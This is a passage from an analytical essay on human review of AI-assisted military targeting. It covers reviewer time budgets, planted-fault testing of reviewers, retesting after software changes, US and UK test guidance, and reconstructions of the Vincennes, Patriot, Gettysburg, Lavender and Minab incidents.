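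The 45-second figure is invented, and a commander should replace it with measured times that include difficult cases. If each input takes a minute at dusk, the same team can check only 36 boats an hour.

### Fitting the checks into the hour

The simplest remedy is to add reviewers. Sixty full checks take 180 minutes, and a fourth reviewer would give the team enough time to do them all with 12 minutes to spare. But the team would still be busy for 94 per cent of its review time, so queues would still form at dusk. Filling the extra seat around the clock would also take about five more trained people, if each can stand watch for about 35 of the week's 168 hours.

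Another remedy is to reduce the number of recommendations to 48 an hour. Merging repeated reports about the same boat has little downside and should come first. After that, the posts would have to raise the estimate a boat must reach to trigger a recommendation. With 12 boats removed each hour, the headquarters would miss a hostile boat about every four hours if one in 50 of those removed were hostile.

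Reviewers could also save full checks for the cases most likely to need them. A sensible rule would require a full check when the components' outputs conflict, or when removing one component's input would change the recommendation. The twelve-metre boat would get one because its estimate falls from 0.91 to 0.50 without the camera label. Every proposal to fire should get a full check, regardless of the components' outputs.

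This rule can fail because components can agree and still be wrong. On the hazy evening, two modules read the same camera and both reported "warship". The rule has to count reports that share source data as one source, or that boat will get only a quick review. The rule also fails if a component doesn't pass on a second choice that would have revealed the disagreement.

Random audits help reveal what the rule misses. Suppose 36 boats an hour get only a quick look, one in 50 of them has a serious component error, and a full check always finds it. About 17 errors would occur each day. If reviewers fully checked six of the 36, chosen at random, they would catch about three of the 17. That is poor protection for any one boat, but after a week the headquarters would have about 1,000 audited cases and a fair idea of the error rate. If the rate were one in ten, the headquarters would know to widen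 the rule for full checks.

The last remedy is a second reviewer who looks at the picture, the track and the radio data and writes down a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation. The Holbrook experiments suggest this could help, since people's first answers were better than the ones they gave after the robot disagreed. A second review takes time and requires access to the source data and a rule for what happens when the two reviewers differ. Two people looking at the same dim picture may also make the same mistake.

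A version that needs fewer resources has one reviewer record their own view before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two similar measures: making the reviewer pause to think before the advice appears, and showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify the output independently, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

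Here is how the three reviewers might combine these measures, with 24 of the 60 boats meeting the rule for a full check:

| Check | Cases an hour | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| Quick look at the picture | 36 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Random audit, extra time after the quick look | 6 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| Second reviewer who has not seen the recommendation | 6 | 5 | 30 |
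| Total | | | 142.5 |

The plan barely fits into 144 minutes, and one busy quarter of an hour would make it overrun. With a fourth reviewer, it would use about three-quarters of the time available. This headquarters therefore needs either a fourth reviewer or fewer recommendations, even though it fully checks only half of the boats.

### The dispute over approval

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress heard from five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions.

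The evidence on unverifiable advice and the time budget both support the critics. The best reply is that approval can work under the right conditions. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, about 80 per cent of the students who had never seen the aid fail still rejected its wrong diagnosis, as did about 95 per cent of those who had seen it fail. Critics can answer that the students had readable source data, only one fault at a time and a few small tasks besides. A reviewer in a fast targeting operation may have neither the data nor the time.

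Annett and Giordano, who want developers to specify which component functions are autonomous, think the final approval comes too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, they argue that algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time a person is asked to approve a strike. At the coastal post, for example, the ranking module has already decided which of six boats the officer looks at first. But requiring approval for every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply throughout.

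The essay describes the idea with a spectrum. A(f) is the system's behaviour, sorted by how quickly it changes, from slow parts such as the mission's aims and policy limits to fast parts such as reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to priorities and acceptable risk. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the behaviour the system actually shows. The essay does not explain how to measure A(f) for a real chain of components, so for now the mathematics is mostly an analogy.

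Before the watch, the commander could decide that the system must never recommend interception based on only one sensor, and that it must ignore camera scores from poor light. If the staff spends two hours on such rules and they govern 1,440 recommendations in a day, that is five seconds per recommendation. Officers can also debate the rules calmly beforehand, which they can't do when a boat is ten minutes away.

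However, setting a rule in the morning does not verify a target that night, because the rule cannot establish whether the upright shape is a winch. Annett and Giordano partly accept this. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they call passive monitoring insufficient and ask for mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, with deeper involvement when the risk is high. Their strongest answer to critics is probably that earlier choices reduce the number of bad recommendations a person has to catch at the end.

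US policy and doctrine meanwhile stress speed, and critics sometimes underrate the argument for it. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he supports using AI in target selection for this reason. A component that processes information that would otherwise go unread can save civilians as well as find enemies.

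Missile defence is the clearest case for speed. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, one of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. That leaves no time for a three-minute check, so people would have to make the important choices beforehand, such as what kind of track allows the interceptor to fire.

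That argument does not extend to every target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Reviewing each target for three minutes would take 100 hours, or 125 hours of staff time if reviewers are available to review for 80 per cent of their time on duty. One or two reviewers on duty at a time could do that. If a proper check of a strike target took two hours, about 52 reviewers would have to be on duty at a time. That is a large team, but a possible one for a major military command. Both numbers would rise if the system also proposed targets that reviewers rejected. Speed on this scale therefore does not by itself rule out review, though we can't tell from Stanley's figure how many people checked the targets or for how long.

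Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Few of the critics would disagree. The dispute is over how much time and evidence such judgment needs, which depends on the harm a delay would cause. Three minutes is twice the time available against the hypersonic missile, about a third of the time available for the twelve-metre boat, and a tiny fraction of the time available for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

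The coastal post can use both approaches. Before the watch, the commander sets the order of checks: the picture, the gap behind the ferry, then the radio match. If only 45 seconds remain when the officer opens the case, they check the picture, and the log records that nobody checked the rest.

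## Testing whether the review catches component errors

A post with a good screen and enough reviewers may still miss a wrong camera label. The direct way to check is to plant errors in the component inputs, give officers an ordinary caseload and count how many errors they catch, which tests the officers and the software together.

### Planting the faults

Testers start with recorded approaches in which someone later established what the boat was. They alter one component input in a few of the recordings and leave the rest alone. At the coastal post, four kinds of fault would make a reasonable first set:

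| Fault | How testers plant it | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Give a known fishing boat the label "armed fast craft, 0.81" | The officer rejects the camera's label |
| Stale record | Attach a frame from twenty minutes earlier to a new label | The officer notices the frame's age and stops relying on it |
| Duplicated source | Feed the post's own assessment back as a headquarters report | The officer removes the headquarters report |
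| Missing sensor | Cut the feed from the radio receiver without an announcement | The officer notes that nobody has checked for a radar signal |

Stale records can lead to deadly strikes. A strike on the first day of the war with Iran hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the targeting coordinates from outdated intelligence.

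Testers should introduce the fault where it would arise in practice, so that the later components process it. If they changed only the label on the screen, the fused estimate would still reflect the old label, and officers might catch the mismatch instead of the error. Xu and Gao found a similar problem in agent logs, where planted errors left traces that software learned to detect. Testers should also choose faults that change the recommendation, because ignoring a harmless fault isn't a bad decision.

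### What to measure

The share of faults caught means little without the false alarm rate, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every fault. Suppose officers in a test stop 45 of 46 faulty cases but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one recommendation in 50 is faulty in service, 1,000 recommendations include 20 faulty ones. At the same rates, the officers would stop nearly all 20, along with 294 of the 980 sound ones.

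Testers should also record how long each case takes, and count a catch as a miss if it comes after the deadline for the decision. Finally, they should ask the officers which component was wrong. If officers stopped 45 faulty cases but named the right component in only 28, they may have stopped the other 17 more from general suspicion than from checking, and nobody would know what to correct in those cases.

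A comparison group shows whether the component rows on the screen help. Half the officers review the cases with the full screen, and half review the same cases with only the written summary. If the true catch rates are 90 and 70 per cent, testers need about 62 faulty cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### How many trials

Suppose a navy wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its review catches at least 90 per cent of wrong labels. The test has to be hard enough that a review below that standard would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. A review that catches exactly 90 per cent has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* faults in a row:

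0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

So it takes 29 trials with no miss. To allow one miss, testers add the chance of missing exactly one fault, which could be any of the *n*. At 45 trials the total is still 0.052, but at 46 it falls below 0.05:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.048

If the review misses no errors, showing a 95 per cent catch rate takes 59 trials, but showing a 99 per cent rate takes 299.

Testers have to choose between 29 and 46 trials before they start. If they plan 29, see one miss and then extend the test to 46, a review that catches just under 90 per cent of faults has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. The longer test is also less likely to fail a good review. A review that catches 99 per cent of faults has a 75 per cent chance of passing the 29-trial test and a 92 per cent chance of passing the 46-trial test.

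Both numbers assume that the trials are independent. If one officer does all 29, the result applies only to that officer. If eight officers share them, an officer who misses one duplicated source will probably miss the next, so 29 is a minimum. The pictures should also differ from trial to trial.

Testers must repeat the test for each type of fault, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If officers catch 98 per cent of wrong labels, stale records and missing sensors, but only 70 per cent of duplicated sources, the average across equal numbers of each is 91 per cent, which looks acceptable. Duplicated sources are easy to miss because every report on the screen may be accurate. In the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure also didn't make people better at catching another.

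Testing four fault types 29 times each takes 116 planted faults. These have to be rare, because people check more carefully when they have recently seen a system fail. At one fault in 50 cases, the test needs 5,800 cases. The regional headquarters handles 60 an hour, so this would take about 97 hours, or twelve eight-hour watches. Planting a fault in one case in 20 cuts the test to five watches, but the officers would probably be more alert than they are in service. I expect most programmes to choose the shorter test, and they should report the fault rate alongside the result.

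### Why component tests are not enough

A classifier's estimate of its own accuracy can be badly wrong when conditions change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the 2021 US Air Force test that Holland Michel cites. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent.

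The program was 90 per cent confident in its answers but only 25 per cent accurate, though people sometimes describe the case as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The labels planted at the coastal post should therefore include wrong ones with high confidence scores, since an officer would be much more likely to question a label that scored 0.55.

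An average can also hide poor performance in bad conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Maven has changed a lot since then, but a test of reviewers in clear weather would still be a poor guide to how well they catch errors on a foggy night.

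Even a component that performs well in the right conditions may not improve the whole system. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, notes that technical measures of module and system performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A change of version at the coastal post shows how this can happen. Suppose the supplier replaces boat classifier 3.2 with version 3.3, and tests both on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats:

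| Version | Hostile boats labelled "armed fast craft" above 0.7 | Harmless boats given the same label above 0.7 | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 80% | 8% | 86% | 10 |
| 3.3 | 95% | 19% | 88% | 5 |

The new classifier is more accurate, so it passes its test. Nobody tests the fusion engine because it hasn't changed, and it still gives the label a ratio of 10. For the twelve-metre boat, the odds should now be 1/20 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 5, or a probability of 0.83, but the screen still shows 0.91.

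Officers who know the old version's usual mistakes may also look for the wrong things in the new version's labels, so their earlier catch rate for wrong labels no longer applies.

### When to test again

A workable rule is that earlier results stop counting for a fault type when a change could affect how often that fault reaches reviewers, or what they see when it does. At the coastal post, the rule leads to different tests for different changes:

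| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Software that should not affect any output, such as a security patch | A replay of recorded cases through the old and new versions |
| A component's version, cut-off score, instructions or sensor | Its own tests, the replay, and planted faults of every type it can cause or hide |
| The screen, the time allowed, the staffing or the rule for full checks | Planted faults of every type |
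| A new component or source, or a new place, season or use | Everything |

The replay is easy to run because it needs no officers. If 1,000 recorded cases produce identical results in both versions, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the change affects fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. If some results differ, the security patch belongs in the second row.

Retesting a system like Maven takes a lot of work because it has 90-day development cycles and its suppliers change. Programmes can release changes in batches so that one round of planted faults covers several of them. Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work, and NASA advises planning them according to mission risk, criticality and where changes are likely. By that standard, programmes should test whether reviewers catch wrong labels on possible targets before testing whether they catch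 mistakes in the order of the fifth and sixth boats.

Officers move on as well, so the planted-fault test should be repeated about once a year even if the software stays the same.

### What official guidance asks for

The closest American text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It says such systems are expected to contain several models, and requires test plans to consider "each model and the combined outcomes of such models". Testers must also evaluate how a model interacts with other components and with the people using it.

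Two of the manual's requirements support planted-fault testing, although it doesn't use that term. Test agencies must evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also keep a set of test data that developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs. But the manual doesn't set a minimum share of errors that users must catch, and test teams define what counts as an adequate test.

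It also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. However, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, for which the department says test procedures still need to mature. It covers the camera classifier at the coastal post but not the language model that added the word "confirmed".

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers useful methods, including failure-path testing, adversarial testing and testing after acceptance. But it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover the coastal post when an officer is in the loop. The guidebook also acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. A separate guidebook covers AI-enabled systems.

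Tradewind AI's checklist includes a question about whether teams plan to update their assessments after adding features, using new kinds of training data or noticing drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance. Where Directive 3000.09 applies, such changes can reopen the directive's review.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) is broader and expressly includes decision support tools and large language models. It requires projects to involve users in testing, including after software updates and retraining. After an update, testers must check existing behaviour as well as new behaviour. If they demonstrated performance in an environment that differs from the final system, they must analyse the differences, such as new hardware or sensor inputs.

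The British document also requires monitoring in service. It says a relevant expert should make additional checks of the AI's output for important or risky decisions. Like the American manual, it leaves each project to define acceptable performance. Part 2, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project that worked with Dstl.

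In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for NATO's science organisation, Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish call for acceptance tests of both individual systems and "systems of systems". They also call for reassessment when someone connects one system to others. The paper isn't British policy, but its advice fits layered architectures well.

It also describes six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO research, which could help explain a failed test. They include having time to decide, being able to change the system's behaviour, and understanding where its information came from and how good that information is. Officers who miss duplicated sources might be short of time, unable to see that two reports share a source, or unable to remove one of them. The first problem needs more staff, the second a better record, and the third a switch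 on the screen.

None of these tests replaces the legal review of a weapon.

### Faults nobody listed

Testers can't list every fault. The Department of Defense says on its developmental testing page that the behavior of machine learning systems often changes chaotically when their inputs change slightly. Engineers can normally test a few points and estimate what happens between them, but only if they can describe how performance varies. The ICRC adds that enemies behave deceptively and can quickly make training data obsolete.

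Testers can list faults by how they appear to the reviewer rather than by cause. Fog, fresh paint and a hacked file can all produce a wrong label. A reviewer who checks the picture may catch the error without knowing its cause, so four fault types cover far more than four causes.

Planted-fault tests don't cover every case. If an attacker uses a real fishing boat with a fishing crew's radar, every component may report accurately, leaving the officer no component error to find. Faults can also occur together. Three sensors with four possible faults each give 12 single faults and 48 pairs affecting two sensors. Testing all 60 cases 29 times each would take 1,740 trials. Testers can instead run all 60 through the chain in software and have officers review only those that change the recommendation without raising a flag.

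Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require suppliers to document known failure modes before they win a contract. This documentation would give testers a better starting list of failures to test, but it wouldn't include failures the supplier hadn't found or show whether a reviewer could catch the known ones.

Monitoring in service can find some of the faults that testers missed. Suppose the camera system processes 500 boats a week and normally labels 4 per cent of them "armed fast craft". That is about 20 labels a week, and random variation would usually leave the count between 11 and 29. If the count rises to 40, either the traffic or the classifier has changed, and someone should look at the pictures.

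The same approach works for reviewers. If officers used to reject 5 per cent of camera labels and now reject 1 per cent, the classifier may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Planting a few faults would help to show which happened.

Monitoring depends on finding out what the boats really were. Patrol crews can report on the boats they intercept, but nobody learns much about a hostile boat that the system classified as harmless and the officer let through. If the post checks only the boats it intercepts, it will find false alarms but miss these more dangerous errors. It therefore also needs to check a random sample of the boats it lets through, which takes patrol time.

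Each new fault found this way should be added to the next planted test. Until that test, the post may have to go back to an earlier version of the component, and the Pentagon's manual tells test organisations to support such rollbacks. Going back to classifier 3.2 would make its old test results valid again only if the fusion engine, the screen and the procedures were also the same as in those tests.

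## Tracing a wrong decision back to a component

Suppose the coastal post still has its original screen, which shows only the map and the written summary, and the officer approves the interception at 18:43:30. The patrol crew, expecting an armed craft, opens fire and injures a fisherman. The upright shape on the foredeck turns out to be a net winch. An investigator has to find out which component was wrong, whether its error changed the recommendation, and whether the officer could have noticed. Each question needs its own answer, because a wrong report may not have changed the recommendation, and one that did may not have been shown to the officer.

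### Reconstructing the decision

The first step is to preserve the logs and software. The post deletes camera frames after 90 days, so an investigator who starts on day 100 will find the label but not the picture. Someone has to switch off automatic deletion and copy the component records, voice recordings and screen settings. They also have to save the boat classifier, radar library, fusion engine ratios and language model instructions that were in use at the time. If the supplier updates boat classifier 3.2 the following week, nobody can re-run the version that produced the label without a saved copy. An office outside both the post and the suppliers should hold the copies, since both have an interest in the result.

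Witnesses should write down what they remember before they see the logs or compare stories. Their memories are evidence of what they believed at the time, and seeing the logs can easily change those memories.

The second step is to rebuild what each component reported and when, using one clock. If the mast's clock ran two minutes fast, its log would date the camera label to 18:44, after the officer had already approved the interception. With the clocks corrected, the timeline might look like this:

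| Time | Event | What the officer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 18:38:20 | Tracker joins two lines across a forty-second gap | One unbroken line on the map |
| 18:41:55 | Radio classifier reports a patrol-craft radar, 0.62 | Nothing |
| 18:42:08 | Camera classifier reports "armed fast craft", 0.81 | Nothing |
| 18:42:09 | Fusion engine reports "hostile, 0.91" | Nothing |
| 18:42:14 | Language model writes "confirmed by three sensors" | The whole summary |
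| 18:43:30 | Officer approves the interception | |

The third step is to fill in the last column, what the officer could see. It should include only information the officer could have reached, which may be less than the system stored. The runner-up label, "fishing boat", might have been on the screen, two clicks away, in a log that only engineers can open, or not recorded at all. Investigators should replay the screen with the officer's own login, because clearance and role can change what appears. They should also check how much time the officer had. This officer had 76 seconds with the summary, which was too short for a three-minute check even if every record was available.

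The last step is to re-run the chain with the suspect input corrected. Investigators should first run it with the original inputs to confirm that they get 0.91 again, since any other result means something is missing from the reconstruction. When they then replace "armed fast craft" with "fishing boat", the estimate falls to 0.17, well below the 0.70 at which the post recommends interception.

They should also correct any other wrong inputs, one at a time. Suppose the boat was carrying the commercial radar, and a match with that radar has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Correcting only the radio match gives 1/20 × 10 × 4 × 1/2 = 1, or a probability of 0.50, which is also below the threshold. Either correction alone would have prevented the recommendation, so the accident can't be traced to a single faulty component. An investigator who stopped after correcting the camera's input would leave an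 out-of-date radar library in service.

Re-running the software can show that the recommendation would have changed, but reviewers can only judge what the officer would have done if the screen had shown something different.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation could compare that data with what the crew told the captain.

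On the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily along a civilian air route from take-off until the missiles hit, and it was passing through about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. But in the last minutes, crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

They also believed it had sent a military identification code, which they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The tapes showed the airliner sending only a code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. Fogarty attributed the mistake to an operator, who had left the interrogator set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, for about 90 seconds after the airliner left. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The reply may have been genuine, but the crew attached it to the wrong aircraft, much as the coastal tracker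 may have joined two boats behind a ferry.

A change of track number may explain the false reports that the airliner was descending. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, and a second ship, USS Sides, gave it 4131. The linked systems kept 4131, and 4474 was later assigned to a different aircraft. Some later analysts think that someone asked about 4474 and got the altitude of an American aircraft that was descending far away. The change of number is on record, but its link to the altitude reports is still a theory. Fogarty's team attributed the reports mainly to stress and to crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

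The correct altitude was available on the ship, but the large screens in front of the captain did not show it, and the small readouts gave a number without a trend. To notice the climb, someone had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Aegis held data that pointed to an airliner, but it did not present the captain with the conclusion "civilian". Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate how well the system performed when they describe the crew as overruling a correct identification.

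Correcting the altitude might have stopped the launch, but this is uncertain because the ship was already fighting and the aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings. The investigation concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he was given, which implies that the main problem was how that information reached him.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends or carries out launches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft. It hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC wrongly dates the incidents to 2004.

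The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had used the Tornado's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Because the criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have, they were broad enough for an aircraft descending towards its base to meet them.

A second component, the identification check, might have corrected the label. The Patriot battery sent an identification query to the Tornado and got no reply. The battery lacked the codes for one mode of identification. The Tornado's equipment probably failed in another mode, perhaps because it lost power, though the board could not prove this.

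The crew could see the label and the missing reply, but the screen didn't show how loose the criteria were. They also couldn't compare their track with anyone else's, because the battery was working alone and its communications equipment had not arrived. The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. It also judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so the most useful correction would have been a later report from the same component.

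US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that had reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, criticised the design more generally. The board described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. Such a system suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question the classifier's output, but the skies over Iraq held many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles.

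### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Identification equipment failed again twenty-one years later, on 22 December 2024 local time, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page command investigation in which investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment.

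The ship's crew had spent hours defending against drones and anti-ship missiles, and mistook the returning jets for another attack. The ship's IFF, the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, was malfunctioning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the combat centre had just changed, and the new operators did not know about the fault. Their screens showed the jets as unknown contacts.

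The danger is easy to put in numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a working IFF gets no reply from one friendly jet in 20 and never gets one from a missile. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a missile. If friendly jets outnumber missiles ten to one, the estimate rises from 9 per cent to 67:

1/10 × 20 = 2

Broken equipment gets no reply from anything, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 9 per cent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault sees the same blank as when working equipment gets no reply.

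Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists problems with other sources besides the IFF: limits of the ship's own radar, radar trouble on the E-2D surveillance aircraft, and interruptions in Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share tracks. Several sources that look independent on a diagram can therefore fail on the same night.

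Even so, the crew had enough information to avoid the mistake. The investigation mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, it concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's statement, which Janes quotes, also cites a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a bad call. A message that friendly aircraft might be under fire spread through command channels, but the ship could still fire in the meantime.

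Fogarty judged the Vincennes captain by what his crew told him, whereas the Gettysburg investigation gave more weight to what the crew could have pieced together. Reviewers of layered systems should expect to be judged by the second standard, because an investigator will ask why nobody used evidence that was available on screen.

### Lavender

No official inquiry has published anything comparable about Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

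The officers described approvals that took about 20 seconds, often just long enough to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Abraham also reported that officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

According to the article, an internal check of several hundred names found that about 10 per cent were wrong. Some of the errors the article describes are easy to trace to a step in the chain. For example, a person might share a name with a Hamas member or use a phone that once belonged to one. In the phone case, the communications data would be accurate but the link between phone and person would be out of date. A reviewer who saw only the score, or checked only the person's sex, could not find that mistake.

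The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The dispute is partly about words, because a database that cross-references sources can also produce a score. But whether analysts examined the underlying intelligence is a factual question, which could be checked with logs of the files each analyst opened, and for how long, before approving. No such logs are public, so the 20-second reviews remain an allegation by several insiders, and no particular strike can be traced to a specific wrong input.

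### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and letters from members of Congress.

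The wrong input was an entry in a target database. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to preliminary findings, US Central Command based its coordinates on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the school was separate from the base by 2016 at the latest, with a fence, its own public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base.

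NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least one analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main target database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary why the school stayed on the list and "continued to be revalidated" after that. Revalidation can make matters worse if it gives an old entry a new date, because the next reader will take the entry for fresh intelligence.

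According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

The accounts don't fully agree. Newser's *Outdated Data May Be Behind US Strike on School* cites early Washington Post reporting that the school was on a target list and may have been misidentified. NDTV cites a later New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school. But a commercial image from 2018 showed the painted walls and a football pitch. Either the staff's image was older than reported, or it wasn't clear enough to show that the building had become a school.

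The error may have been visible to some people but not others. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform used to develop targets. If that is right, the age of the data was visible to at least some of the people responsible, although the analyst's note about the building was not.

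Bloomberg's sources instead say that some staff at Central Command expected Maven, which drew on the same intelligence, to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development platform but were not passed on to Maven, or if commanders dismissed them before Maven's users saw the target, but neither explanation has been established.

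Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since reportedly changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That could help, but only if the new check can read records such as the analyst's note.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the school strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. That finding concerns how people used the system. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school.

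The re-run test helps separate these causes, at least as a thought experiment. If the database entry is corrected to "school" and nothing else changes, the site should drop off the list. If Maven is removed but the entry stays the same, the staff still receive a site marked as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent picture. But years of human review had already failed to correct the entry, so the error might still have gone unnoticed.

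NDTV reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory. A UN investigation concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which Article 57 requires.

The first step in a reconstruction has gone poorly in this case. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Yet a standard third-stage intelligence review, which would have examined all the relevant imagery, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them. Another official told him that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.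 The official also said that the inquiry's findings, delivered in April, needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The House and Senate versions of the defence bill contain language intended to force the report's release.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

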